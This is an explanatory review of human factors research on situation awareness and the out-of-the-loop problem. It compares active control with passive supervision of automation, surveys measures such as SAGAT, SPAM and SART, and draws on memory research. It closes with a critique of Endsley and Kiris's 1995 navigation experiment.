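# Active and passive information processing under automation, and what operators understand of the system's state

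## Supervising a machine and the difference between acting on information and watching it

In supervisory control, a machine performs a task while a person oversees it and intervenes when needed. An airline pilot does this while the autopilot flies, a refinery operator while a computer adjusts the valves, and a programmer while an AI agent writes code. The supervisor has less to do than before but is still responsible, and has to notice, diagnose and fix the problem when the machine fails or meets a case it cannot handle. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have investigated since the 1970s whether people who supervise a system understand it less well than people who run it. Supervising may reduce understanding because it changes how a person thinks. A pilot flying by hand has to use each instrument reading to decide what to do next, while a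 pilot watching the autopilot can take in the same reading without making any decision.

Most of the field takes its definition of "understanding" from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding (or comprehending) what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what they will do next. An air traffic controller, whose goal is to keep aircraft apart, perceives that two aircraft are at the same altitude, comprehends that their courses cross, and projects that in four minutes they will be too close. People can be good at one level and poor at another. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) describes an earlier test of chess players in which comprehension of the current position separated novices from better players. It did not separate intermediate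 players from masters, but questions about the future of the game did.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) gathered fourteen systematic reviews of how researchers measure situation awareness and found no definition that everyone accepts. Some critics think the term is only a label for several mental activities, and others think Endsley's three levels oversimplify a continuous cycle of expecting, looking and revising. All fourteen reviews nonetheless refer to these levels, which distinguish seeing a reading from knowing what it means, a difference that matters for supervisors.

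### Out of the loop

The "loop" in "out of the loop" is a control loop, in which someone senses the state of a system, acts to bring it closer to a goal, and senses the result. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces one of the earliest uses of the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, in which a computer directs planes while the human controller stays outside the loop. Experiments over the following decade found that pilots outside the manual loop were slower to detect changes in how the system responded, and recovered less well.

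People removed from control are less able to notice a failure, understand it and take over, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four problems. Operators fail to notice changes, usually after watching for a long time (the vigilance decrement). They trust the automation too much and check it less than its reliability warrants (complacency). They lose situation awareness, and their manual skills decay. Any of these could cause a late or clumsy takeover, but only the loss of situation awareness is directly about understanding, so a bad takeover does not show that the operator misunderstood anything.

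Kaber and Endsley's own accident cases show how hard it is to tell lost understanding from complacency. In one, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not know about the engine until the compensation ended, and the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before recovering. In the other, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats in the wrong position. The crew relied on an automatic warning system, which failed, and nobody checked by hand. Only one person aboard survived. The 747 case fits lost understanding well, since the pilot could see that the aircraft was flying normally but did not know what was keeping it that way. The Detroit accident looks at least as much like complacency, because the crew never collected the information they needed to understand the aircraft's state.

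### Supervisor, monitor and passive information processor

Kaber and Endsley argue that when designers automate everything they can, the operator ends up in one of three roles, and that people are ill-suited to all of them. A supervisor watches a computer control a process, agrees or disagrees with the computer, takes direct control after an error, and then goes back to supervising. A monitor scans displays and waits for a critical event, such as the pointer on a temperature gauge moving past a limit. The monitor takes few actions but often has too many indicators to check. A passive information processor observes the actions of another operator or a computer, tries to understand them, and accepts or rejects them.

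Monitoring, supervising and passive information processing are very similar roles. All of them require the person to scan displays and to take over when something fails. Kaber and Endsley acknowledge that people often treat monitoring and supervising as the same thing, but they distinguish the supervisor as having wider powers. A supervisor can choose a plan for dealing with a failure, direct the system to a new goal, and decide from moment to moment whether the person or the computer has control. They draw no such line between the supervisor and the passive information processor. They describe those two roles as much alike, and the difference seems to be one of emphasis.

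The last role is also less clearly "passive" than its name suggests. Kaber and Endsley define it by what the person does not do, which is plan, decide, select responses and carry them out. Yet the person has to understand what the controller is doing, and rejecting an action is itself a decision. Nothing in the job requires shallow thought. Kaber and Endsley hold that understanding suffers anyway because the person is not involved in the control loop, and they cite a 1995 navigation experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris. But "passive" in this sense describes a division of labor, and a claim about how the person thinks needs separate evidence.

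### Involvement and depth of processing

Involvement is how much of a task a person performs, counting work such as planning, deciding and carrying out. Active processing is using information to predict, plan, decide or act. Passive processing is taking in information about another agent's actions without using it to predict, plan or decide. An observer can establish a person's involvement by looking at who does what, but researchers have to infer either kind of processing because it takes place in the person's head.

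Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan, drew a similar distinction for driving. They define a driver as "in the loop" when physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation, and "on the loop" when monitoring while the automation has control. A driver who isn't monitoring is "out of the loop", even if they are steering. Monitoring requires understanding the situation and how it will develop, not just looking at the road, but an experienced driver on a familiar road may do this more or less automatically, without conscious effort. The group treats these states as a continuum.

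Suppose that on a highway a van is coming up fast behind a slow truck in the next lane. A driver at the wheel sees the gap closing, expects the van to pull out, and eases off the accelerator. She is highly involved and processing actively. Behind her is a man who has driven the same commute for ten years and is thinking about a meeting. He holds his lane and his distance perfectly well, but each correction is a practiced response to lane markings and brake lights, and he has formed no expectation about the van. He performs the whole task with very little active processing. (Acting belongs in the definition because choosing an action normally takes some thought; habit can supply the action without the choice.)

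When automation does the steering and braking, a supervisor can still process information actively. One supervisor watches the van, predicts that it will pull out, and checks whether her own car is slowing early enough. She does none of the driving, but she keeps making predictions and testing them against what happens on the road. Another supervisor watches the same van, sees it pull out and his car slow down, finds nothing wrong, and goes on watching. He does none of the driving either, and he processes what he sees passively. An eye tracker might record much the same gaze for both supervisors, which is a problem for studies of automated driving because they have relied mostly on measures of visual attention.

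The distinction also affects how to interpret the standard experiment, in which some people control a system and others watch it. Giving people control directly changes their involvement and may change their processing, but it also changes other things. Merat and colleagues note that a driver who gives up steering loses some bodily and visual cues, and may also turn their attention away from the road. If the people in control then understand more, active processing is only one possible explanation. If understanding depends on processing, a designer might keep supervisors informed by having them predict and judge while the machine performs the task, but if it depends on involvement itself, the designer has to give them back part of the task.

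Charles Billings, a researcher at Ohio State University, drew a similar distinction in his commentary in Garland and Endsley's 1995 conference volume, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. He wrote that a person must be both informed of a system's operation and involved in it to keep command of the system. Billings also doubted that anyone could measure situation awareness itself, which he considered an abstraction. He thought investigators could measure the processes by which people become aware of a situation and the state of awareness that results.

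### Measuring comprehension

Task performance is an unreliable guide to what an operator understood. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. A skilled operator can recover from a failure without understanding its cause, and someone who fully understands the cause may be out of practice at the controls.

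Researchers therefore ask operators questions. The best-known freeze probe is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, hides the displays, and asks about the situation at each of the three levels. The experimenter then scores the answers for accuracy against those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation.

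In a hypothetical example, an operator supervises a simulated chemical reactor whose computer keeps the temperature near 180 degrees by opening a coolant valve. Over half an hour, the reaction starts to give off more heat, and the computer opens the valve from 40 to 90 percent. The experimenter then freezes the simulation and asks the operator six questions.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Operator's answer | Score |
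|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the temperature? | 181 degrees | 181 degrees | 1 |
| Perception | How far open is the coolant valve? | 90 percent | 90 percent | 1 |
| Perception | Which pump is running? | Pump B | Pump B | 1 |
| Comprehension | Is the reaction giving off more heat than half an hour ago? | Yes | No | 0 |
| Comprehension | How much cooling does the computer have in reserve? | Very little | Plenty | 0 |
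| Projection | What will the temperature do if this trend continues? | Rise | Stay near 180 | 0 |

The operator answered all three perception questions correctly but neither of the two comprehension questions. They know every reading but have missed what the readings mean together, which is that the temperature is steady only because the computer is using up its cooling. The pooled score of 50 percent would not show this, because a colleague who could not recall a single reading but knew that the cooling was running out, and answered the last three questions correctly, would get the same score. Moens and colleagues report that combining all the questions into one score is one of the practices that weaken the method.

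A low comprehension score can have more than one cause. Billings distinguished the awareness an operator actually has from the awareness a perfect observer could attain with the available information. If the reactor display never showed the valve's history, the operator's error might be the designer's fault rather than a result of passive processing.

SAGAT can also underrate people who know where to look for information, because it tests them with the displays hidden. Durso and colleagues point out that a controller does not need to memorize an aircraft's call sign if he or she can find it when it is time to speak to the pilot.

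The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while they work, with their displays still on. Durso and colleagues tried it, alongside SAGAT, on twelve air traffic control instructors handling simulated traffic. The experimenter rang the controller's landline, read out one question and timed the answer. Some questions concerned the present ("Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?") and some the future, such as whether two aircraft would be traffic for each other. The controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up the phone and about four more to answer. Since they could look things up, most answers were correct, and response time was the main measure.

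If the same operator were asked the reactor question about heat in this way, he might look at the valve's history, work out that the reaction must be heating up, and answer correctly after twelve seconds, compared with three for a question about the temperature (the numbers are again invented). Judged by accuracy alone, he understood the situation, but the delay suggests that he came to understand it only because someone asked. He might also have been slow because he was busy, and Moens and colleagues report correlations between SPAM scores and workload. Operators can also put off a question until a quiet moment, so the test samples the times when they have attention to spare.

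SAGAT is the stronger instrument on the available evidence. Moens and colleagues report that it detected the expected difference in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, compared with 64 percent for SPAM. This comparison relies largely on reviews by Endsley, who devised SAGAT, and it counts a study as a miss when the expected difference did not appear, even if no difference existed. Reviewers also disagree about which method disturbs people more. By one count, SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of fifteen studies and SAGAT in none of eleven, but other reviewers consider SAGAT more intrusive because it freezes the task.

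The choice of questions may matter as much as the choice of method. In the SAGAT condition of the 1999 study, controllers who correctly answered more questions about the future had fewer control actions left at the end, while those who correctly answered more about the present had more left. The four controllers who did well only on the present averaged 24 remaining actions, and the two who did well only on the future averaged 8. These groups are tiny, and with three two-choice questions of each type, someone guessing at random would count as doing well half the time. Still, a test with questions only about the present could rank operators quite differently from one with questions only about the future.

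The most common self-rating measure, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks people to judge things like the demands on their attention and how well they understood the situation. It is easy to use and interrupts very little, but operators who have missed something don't know they missed it. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between SART and the probes. In one study, which recorded both the accuracy of people's answers and their confidence in them, SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy. Success can also inflate the ratings, since people who have done well tend to assume that they understood. Durso's controllers rated their own understanding at 44 out of 51 on average, and those who rated it higher tended to leave more work undone. This is weak evidence because the study had only twelve controllers. Durso and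 colleagues suspect that the controllers were rating how well they understood the present, perhaps while neglecting what was coming next.

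## How working with information could improve memory and understanding

In the reactor example, an operator who reads "90 percent" on the display has perceived the position of the coolant valve. To understand why it matters, she has to remember that the valve was at 40 percent half an hour ago and know that the extra coolant should have lowered the temperature. The temperature hasn't fallen, so the reaction must be giving off more heat. If she also notices that the valve has opened 50 points in that half hour and has only 10 left, she can work out that at that rate the cooling will reach its limit in about six minutes.

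The supervisor could do all of this without touching the valve, but an operator who worked it by hand would find most of it hard to avoid. He would tend to remember the earlier settings because he chose them. Before each adjustment, he would expect the temperature to fall by some amount, and he would notice if it fell by less. To plan the next ten minutes, he would have to consider how much cooling he had left. The supervisor doesn't have to consider this, because the computer holds the temperature steady whether she does or not.

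Understanding a flow of events takes mental work, even for someone who only watches. In *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, Adams and Pew (1990) describe situation awareness as something a pilot constructs, using mental resources that the rest of the job also needs. On their account, a signal activates memories of its familiar parts, which then activate memories of what has usually accompanied them, such as likely causes, exceptions and responses. A pilot who recognizes the whole pattern can get from symptom to response almost automatically, but has to work out the meaning of a new pattern through slow, deliberate thought.

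Adams and Pew also borrow an idea from research on reading. A reader holds a few things in mind at any moment and can easily recall a fuller picture of the scene. Recalling anything else takes effort or a strong cue. By analogy, a pilot following the glideslope, the radio beam that leads down to the runway, will readily notice a change in its indicator and will also quickly notice an engine noise that doesn't belong to a landing. But the pilot will be poorly prepared for an unrelated radio message just before touchdown. The analogy is limited because a pilot has to work out which events matter as they arrive, without an author to arrange them.

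Doing a task may help people understand it by keeping the relevant knowledge in mind, but it may also make them slower to understand anything else. Adams and Pew's account of the 1987 Detroit accident illustrates this danger. The crew had begun their checklist properly, but air traffic control interrupted them before they reached the flaps. A change of runway and confusion about the taxiway then took up their attention. When the aircraft got into trouble on takeoff, the crew were processing information actively but wrongly blamed windshear, a sudden change in the wind, because they had received a windshear alert.

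### Levels of processing

Craik and Lockhart (1972) gave the best-known account of why working on information should make people remember it, in *Levels of Processing*. They proposed that memory is a by-product of perception. Someone who sees a word analyzes its lines and angles, recognizes it, and may then connect it with other things they know. Craik and Lockhart call an analysis deeper the more it deals with meaning, and hold that deeper analysis leaves a longer-lasting trace. Repeating an analysis at the same level keeps an item in mind for the moment but does not improve later memory. On this view, a supervisor who looks at the thermometer thirty times and reads 180 each time may remember little more about the reactor than after one look.

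Much of their evidence came from experiments in which people worked on words without trying to learn them. In Tresselt and Mayzner's experiment, some people crossed out the vowels, some copied the words, and some judged how well each word fit the concept "economic". Those who judged the words later recalled four times as many as those who crossed out vowels, and twice as many as those who copied. All three groups did something to the words, so activity alone cannot explain the difference. In Schulman's experiment, people scanned lists either for words containing the letter A or for words naming living things. Both groups mostly spent about the same time on each word, but those scanning for living things did better on a surprise recognition test. Craik and Tulving (1975), in *Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory*, then ran ten experiments that controlled depth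 through the questions people answered about each word.

The weak point is the term "depth", because if researchers infer that people processed a word deeply only from the fact that they remembered it, deep processing cannot explain why they remembered it. Craik and Lockhart criticized the same fault in the concept of a "chunk", the unit in which short-term memory supposedly holds information, which they said was difficult to define independently of its effects on memory. They also called their own proposal a framework rather than a theory. Thirty years later, in *Levels of processing* (2002), Craik was still discussing how to measure depth.

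It would be circular to infer shallow processing from supervisors' wrong answers and then use it to explain those answers. Experiments on memory for words partly avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the task beforehand, and judging whether a word names a living thing requires considering its meaning. A comparable experiment on supervisors would leave the computer in control throughout and ask some of them to predict a valve's next position and others only to report its current one.

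The best kind of processing also depends on the test. Craik and Lockhart cite an experiment by Eagle and Leiter in which some people were free to learn words in their own way, while others also had a task to perform. The first group recalled more words but was worse at recognizing them. Similarly, a reactor operator who has been thinking about heat might answer a question about the trend well but forget which pump is running.

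These word experiments tested only memory, and an operator can remember that the valve is 90 percent open without knowing what that implies. Craik later argued that memory is a mental activity that shares its processes with attention, perception, comprehension and action. His argument makes it reasonable to expect that thinking about what a reading means will help both memory and comprehension.

### The generation effect

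Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested whether people remember a word better when they produce it themselves. In their first experiment, 24 psychology students each went through 100 cards. Half the students saw a word and the first letter of its partner, such as "rapid" and "f", along with a rule such as "synonym", which led nearly everyone to "fast". The other half saw the complete pair. All the students said both words aloud, so the two groups spoke the same words. Immediately afterward, they were tested on picking the word they had said earlier from three options. The students who had generated the words recognized more of them and were more confident in their answers.

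Slamecka and Graf found the same advantage when each student generated some words and read others, when students were not told about the test in advance, and when they had to recall the words without seeing any options. The advantage was not reliably smaller for rhymes than for synonyms. This is hard to explain by depth of processing, since people can find a rhyme by sound alone.

They found that producing "cave" from "save" improved students' recognition of "cave" but not of "save", even though the students had to read "save" to find the rhyme. The results of a recall test were less clear. Students recalled 68 percent of the words they had generated and 61 percent of those they had read. They recalled 53 percent of the cue words when they had generated the rhyme and 51 percent when they had read it. Generating seemed to help more with the generated words than with the cues, but the difference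 between the two benefits was not statistically reliable. If the recognition result holds for displays, an operator who works out that the reaction is heating up may remember that conclusion well but remember the readings behind it no better than a bystander would.

McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, combined 310 experiments from 126 articles. The average benefit was about ten percentage points. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, and extrapolating to very large samples reduced the benefit to eight points. It also varied with the material, the design of the experiment and the kind of detail people had to remember:

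| Comparison | Remembered after reading | Remembered after generating | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 48% | 58% | +10 |
| Words | 47% | 60% | +13 |
| Numbers | 39% | 60% | +21 |
| Nonwords | 44% | 44% | 0 |
| Same people read and generated | 46% | 60% | +14 |
| Different people read and generated | 50% | 57% | +7 |
| Context such as an item's source or location | 62% | 70% | +8 |
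| Visual details such as color or typeface | 59% | 54% | −5 |

The result for nonwords suggests that generating helps only when the material already means something to the person, so a trainee who doesn't yet know what a reading means might gain little from producing it. The loss for visual details is less certain than the other results because its confidence interval includes zero, but it fits the idea that generating directs attention toward meaning and away from appearance.

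Hirshman and Bjork (1988) had warned that experiments in which the same people read and generate inflate the effect, partly because people may pay more attention to the words they generate. The seven-point figure is therefore the better guide to operators who spend a whole session either controlling or supervising. Generating items can also disrupt memory for their order, according to a passage quoted in Matuschak's research notes, *Generation effect*. As a result, people who generate a whole list often freely recall no more of it than people who read one. Generating might not help an operator who needs to know whether the valve opened before or after a pump changed.

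Mental effort does not explain the benefit well. McCurdy and colleagues found that difficult generation tasks improved memory by 17 points and easy ones by 18. Freedom to choose what to generate seemed to matter more. People who received only a cue word remembered 64 percent of what they generated, compared with 53 percent for people who also received a rule and part of the answer. Perhaps an operator who makes a plan gains more than one who fills in a missing value. But people who choose freely may produce words they would have remembered anyway.

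Hirshman and Bjork concluded that generation works through two mechanisms, because no single one could explain how the effect changed between cued and free recall. In the version McCurdy and colleagues tested, generating an item improves memory for it and also strengthens its links with other items, including the cue. The stronger links are more promising for supervisors, because comprehension depends on relating readings to one another. However, participants in these experiments worked with words and did not have to understand causal relationships between them.

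### Remembering a situation that keeps changing

The words in these experiments never changed, so remembering more of them was always better. An air traffic controller has to remember an aircraft's altitude and then replace it with a new one a minute later. *Effect of Active and Passive Control on Air Traffic Controller Dynamic Memory* (Rantanen, 1993) reviews research on this kind of memory, called dynamic memory, and then tests it under manual and automated control. Dynamic memory deals with a continuous stream of changing information that a person may need at any moment. It includes discarding outdated information, which the psychologist David Hopkin considered an important part of a controller's work.

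In the laboratory, people seem to be bad at keeping track of several objects whose attributes keep changing. Yntema's subjects made mistakes with only two or three objects. Neville Moray, another human factors researcher, noticed that controllers kept track of far more. He suggested that by handling the flights, they in a sense generate the information they have to remember. A controller who tells a pilot to descend to 8,000 feet has produced that number, much as Slamecka and Graf's students produced the word "fast".

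Moray recognized an obvious problem with the comparison. Yntema's participants tracked unrelated letters, shapes, and names of animals and foods, whereas an altitude means a great deal to a controller. Experience could explain much of the difference, as it does for chess masters, who recognize thousands of familiar positions. Controllers also make the traffic easier to remember. Rantanen describes how they line up arriving aircraft at the same altitude and speed, so they can follow one string instead of many separate flights. Someone who watched the string without having arranged it would also find it easier to remember.

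Controllers also know what they intend to do. Krol found that they considered their workload lighter when directing an aircraft than when only monitoring it on radar. Moray's explanation was that a controller who has given an instruction can predict roughly where the aircraft will be, while one who is only monitoring has to allow for whatever the pilot might do. This advantage comes from having information as well as processing it, and a computer that displayed its plans could give a supervisor some of the same information.

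Experiments by Koriat, Ben-Zur and Nussbaum give more direct evidence of how people process information. People remembered instructions better when they expected to carry them out than when they expected only to recall them, even when the experimenters then asked them to recall the instructions instead. A supervisor who seriously expects to take over might therefore remember more without touching the controls.

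None of this shows that generating information helps people discard it. Suppose a controller clears a flight to 8,000 feet and two minutes later clears it to 10,000. She generated both numbers. Craik and Lockhart argue that deeper processing slows forgetting, which is unhelpful once an altitude no longer applies. She may keep the two numbers apart because she remembers why she changed the instruction, but that depends on how she organizes and retrieves what she knows, which Craik and Lockhart explicitly left out of their framework.

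Operators can also generate incorrect information. Slamecka and Graf removed the few words that students had generated incorrectly before scoring the recognition tests, but no one removes an operator's errors this way. An operator who wrongly predicts that the temperature will stay at 180 may interpret new readings in light of that prediction.

### Active movement and attentive watching

Research on perception has also compared active and passive subjects, and has run into a difficulty that affects studies of automation. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews the work of the psychologist Richard Held, who in the 1950s and 1960s studied people and animals that moved themselves and others that were moved passively. In one experiment, people looked at their hand through a prism that shifted the image sideways. They learned to correct for the shift when they moved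 the hand themselves, but not when an experimenter moved it or when it stayed still.

Held's team found a similar difference between prism wearers who walked and those whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair. People who controlled the wheelchair themselves still did not adapt. The team concluded that feedback had to come from the behavior being adjusted, in this case walking, so deciding where to go was not enough. This matters for pilots and drivers who lose feedback through their hands when automation steers.

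The most famous experiment used pairs of kittens raised in the dark. For three hours a day over eight weeks, one kitten walked around a lighted carousel and pulled the other along, so that both saw much the same things. The researchers tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked distinguished the drop from the shallow side, but those that had been pulled showed no sign of doing so.

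Other researchers had trouble replicating these results. One group suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings. They raised kittens that could not walk around, but gave some toy racing cars to watch and let others set a go-cart moving by lifting their heads. These kittens learned to distinguish depth, while kittens that had similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. The toy cars are the better test of the role of attention because the kittens could watch them closely while remaining passive in Held's sense, whereas the go-cart gave kittens some control.

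By the end of this debate, most researchers thought that moving oneself helped people adapt but was not essential. Bermejo and colleagues argue that "active" and "passive" each combine several things that can vary separately, including who starts a movement, who controls it and who monitors it. In an automation experiment, telling people to watch the computer determines only who controls the task. If the watchers then understand less than people working by hand, the experimenter cannot tell whether watching led to poorer understanding or some of them had stopped watching.

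### Predictions for perception, comprehension and projection

The research gives little reason to expect that people who control a system have a general advantage in perception. They should remember values they set themselves, such as an altitude they assigned. They may be no better at remembering readings they only used, and could be slightly worse at remembering details such as the color of a warning. Someone who only watches might remember these readings and details better, if controlling the system takes attention that a watcher can give to the displays.

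Comprehension should improve when the task makes people relate readings to one another. The reactor operator who adjusts the valve by hand has a reason to connect its position with the temperature, unless adjusting it has become a habit. Understanding also depends on longer experience. Bainbridge (1983) describes how an operator who teaches himself to control a plant uses ideas about how the process might behave to think of strategies to try. He can find a strategy that works for an unusual fault only if he knows the process well enough. Supervisors who have never had to build that knowledge may pay close attention to every reading and still fail to understand the fault.

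Active processing is most likely to improve projection, because people who plan an action have to consider what will happen next. Their advantage over supervisors should shrink if supervisors also make predictions or if the computer shows them its plan. It could disappear or reverse after an unexpected failure, when the person in control may keep expecting events that the failure has made impossible.

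## The 1995 navigation experiment and the rival explanations of its result

Endsley and Kiris's 1995 paper, *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, reported that handing a decision to a machine damaged comprehension more than perception, as we would expect if people understand more when they have to work out what their information means. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. The system then failed, and they had to decide without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris concluded that a shift from active to passive processing was "most likely responsible" for the lower awareness, and Kaber and Endsley rely on this result when they argue that passive roles damage understanding.

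### The route problem and the five levels of control

Two years earlier, Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, had given a car navigation task to 45 students and 45 Air Force pilots. One of its problems shows what such a decision involves. A driver reaches the edge of town and has to choose among three roads. The driver is running late and can afford only four gallons of gas. A simulated expert system attaches a probability to each road, as a sign of its confidence in that choice:

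| Road | Gas needed | Time | Expert system's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4.2 gallons | 2 h 10 min | 25% |
| Two-lane highway | 3.2 gallons | 2 h 30 min | 63% |
| One-lane main road | 3.0 gallons | 3 h 5 min | 12% |

The freeway is the quickest, but it needs more gas than the driver's limit allows. The one-lane road is within the limit but takes 35 minutes longer than the highway, so the highway is the best choice. To work this out without the expert system, a person has to check each road's gas use against the limit and then compare the times of the roads that remain.

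In the 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris varied how much of the decision the person made. They used levels of automation that Endsley had proposed in a 1987 paper on expert systems for cockpits. The levels combine five roles: suggesting an option, deciding on one, concurring with a decision, vetoing it, and acting on it.

| Level | The person's role | The expert system's role |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Decide and act | None |
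| Decision support | Decide and act | Suggest |
| Consensual AI | Concur | Decide and act |
| Monitored AI | Veto | Decide and act |
| Full automation | None | Decide and act |

In the gas problem, decision support would recommend the highway and leave the driver to choose a road. Consensual AI would pick the highway but would not act until the driver agreed. Monitored AI would take the highway unless the driver objected. Under full automation, the driver could only watch.

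These levels specify a person's involvement but not how much the person thinks. With decision support, for example, a driver can click on the road with the highest percentage without looking at the gas figures. Endsley and Kiris's conclusion about processing therefore depends on an assumption about what most people do when someone or something else makes the decision for them.

### Slower decisions and poorer comprehension

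After the expert system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves. People lost the most awareness under full automation, and less when they kept some control. In later accounts of the experiment, Endsley reported that automation impaired comprehension but left perception largely intact.

To illustrate with the gas problem, a perception question might ask how much gas the freeway needs, and a comprehension question might ask whether that amount is within the driver's limit. Someone who answers "4.2 gallons" and then "yes" has read the figure without comparing it with the limit. A person can hardly choose a road without making that comparison, but doesn't need to make it when watching the system choose the highway.

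The slower decisions are harder to interpret, because how long someone takes to make a choice is a poor measure of how well they understand it. In the 1993 study, participants also chose among three courses of action in pictured air combat scenes. The students had never flown, yet they answered about as quickly as the pilots. They missed the best option 42 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the pilots. Endsley and Kiris suspected that the students were guessing. Pure guessing would have missed the best option about two-thirds of the time, so the students must have got something from the display, but they didn't answer quickly because they understood the scenes as well as the pilots did.

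Lack of practice could also slow decisions after a failure. Someone who has just solved several route problems by hand has a routine, perhaps checking the gas first and then the time, while someone who has been watching has to devise one. The link between low awareness and slow decisions does not show that low awareness caused the delay, because lack of recent practice would also be most severe under full automation, where awareness was lowest.

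Carmody and Gluckman had reported a similar finding in 1993, in *Task Specific Effects of Automation and Automation Failure on Performance, Workload and Situational Awareness*. When they automated parts of a simulated flight task, comprehension was again the level of awareness that declined. Because the finding appeared in both flying and route planning, the 1995 result is less likely to have come from some oddity of the gas-and-time problems. The agreement does less to explain the result, because automating part of a flight task can change a person's workload, trust and feedback as well as how they process information.

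### How each explanation works

The 1995 paper considered reduced vigilance, complacency, changed feedback and passive processing as sources of the out-of-the-loop problem. Each would reduce awareness in a different way and suggest a different remedy.

The vigilance decrement is a failure of sustained attention, so the loss should be small in the first few minutes and then grow. It should affect perception first. If a refinery operator never notices that a pressure has risen, he will also fail to understand what the rise implies, but only because he is missing a fact. An alarm that drew his attention to the gauge should restore most of his understanding.

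Complacency involves a judgment, even if unspoken, that checking the system is a waste of effort because it has been right so far. Kaber and Endsley associate complacency with highly reliable automation, which people easily come to trust. On this explanation, people should check less as reliability rises, and more after they have seen the system make a mistake. Experiments by Victor Riley, described in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on complacency, cast doubt on the second prediction. In these experiments, people could let an automated aid sort characters into letters and numbers. Students were no less likely to use the aid after it had failed, and a third of the pilots in a follow-up experiment kept using it throughout the failure.

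The changed-feedback explanation concerns the information that reaches the person. An autopilot that holds a wing level against a failing engine also hides the pull that a pilot would have felt through the controls. In their 1993 report, Endsley and Kiris point out that pilots used to know which sensor a piece of data came from and how far to trust it. An expert system that collects the data automatically and merges it into one recommendation can hide both. If lost feedback explains the result, people should do badly on questions about the hidden information in particular, and putting that information back on the display should help even someone who only watches.

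By contrast, people who process information passively still take it in. Their comprehension and projection should therefore suffer, but not their perception, both early and late in a session. Louder alarms and fuller displays would help little. People would need a reason to relate the facts to one another.

Mind wandering is another possible explanation, which the 1995 paper did not separate from the others. A person's thoughts turn to something unrelated, often while their eyes stay on the display. Undemanding, uneventful supervision makes this easy. Mind wandering overlaps with the vigilance decrement and may be one of its causes, but it can begin within a minute or two, and it comes and goes. It also differs from complacency, since someone who distrusts a machine can still start thinking about something else while watching it. If mind wandering explains the result, a person's answers should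 be worst about whatever happened while their thoughts were elsewhere.

| Explanation | Perception | Comprehension | What should change the size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Falls | Falls because facts are missing | Time on watch, alarms |
| Complacency | Falls for whatever people stop checking | Falls | Reliability, experience of errors |
| Changed feedback | Falls for whatever automation hides | Falls where it depends on hidden facts | The display and other cues |
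| Mind wandering | Falls during lapses | Falls during lapses | Whether thoughts were on the task |
| Passive processing | Largely unaffected | Falls | Having to predict, compare or decide |

A real case can fit more than one explanation. A NASA lecture on why people cope badly with automation failures separates noticing that something is wrong from understanding what it is. It classifies the case of the 747 that fell toward the Pacific as complacency, because the crew failed to monitor engine thrust. The same accident also fits lost understanding, and it fits changed feedback because the autopilot was masking the effect of the bad engine. Investigators can't rerun the flight with a less trusted autopilot or a better display to test these explanations.

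Incident reports suggest that attention often fails for reasons unconnected with the depth of processing. Gawron reproduces an analysis by Debra Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents that aviation staff reported between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common type of awareness error, and distraction by another task was the most common reason for it. Gawron's example is the Eastern Air Lines L-1011 that crashed near Miami in 1972. The crew were thinking hard about a problem with a landing-gear light while the aircraft slowly lost height.

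The same review includes Endsley's classification of fourteen aviation accidents. Twelve involved an error of perception by someone in the cockpit or the control tower, seven involved an error of comprehension, and some involved both. In the 1995 experiment, comprehension suffered but perception did not. The accidents show that awareness in aviation does not usually fail this way, although they cannot show the effects of automation because many of them had little to do with it.

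### The argument by elimination

Endsley and Kiris seem to argue by elimination that people working with the expert system had poorer comprehension because they saw the information but did less with it. A vigilance decrement would have left them unaware of basic facts, but they knew these. Complacency, if it means not looking at the information, should have had the same effect. Giving up the decision also removed little feedback, since a route problem on a screen has nothing like the feel of a steering wheel. Across the levels of automation, people who kept more control lost less comprehension, which also supports this explanation.

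The case against vigilance as the explanation is good, mostly because of the task's likely brevity rather than the perception scores. Vigilance takes time to decline. In the 1993 study, people took about 16 seconds to answer each of six navigation problems, or just over a minute and a half of deciding. If the 1995 sessions were similar, nobody had to stay vigilant for long. That would also limit what we can infer from the experiment about a night shift in a control room, where vigilance may matter far more.

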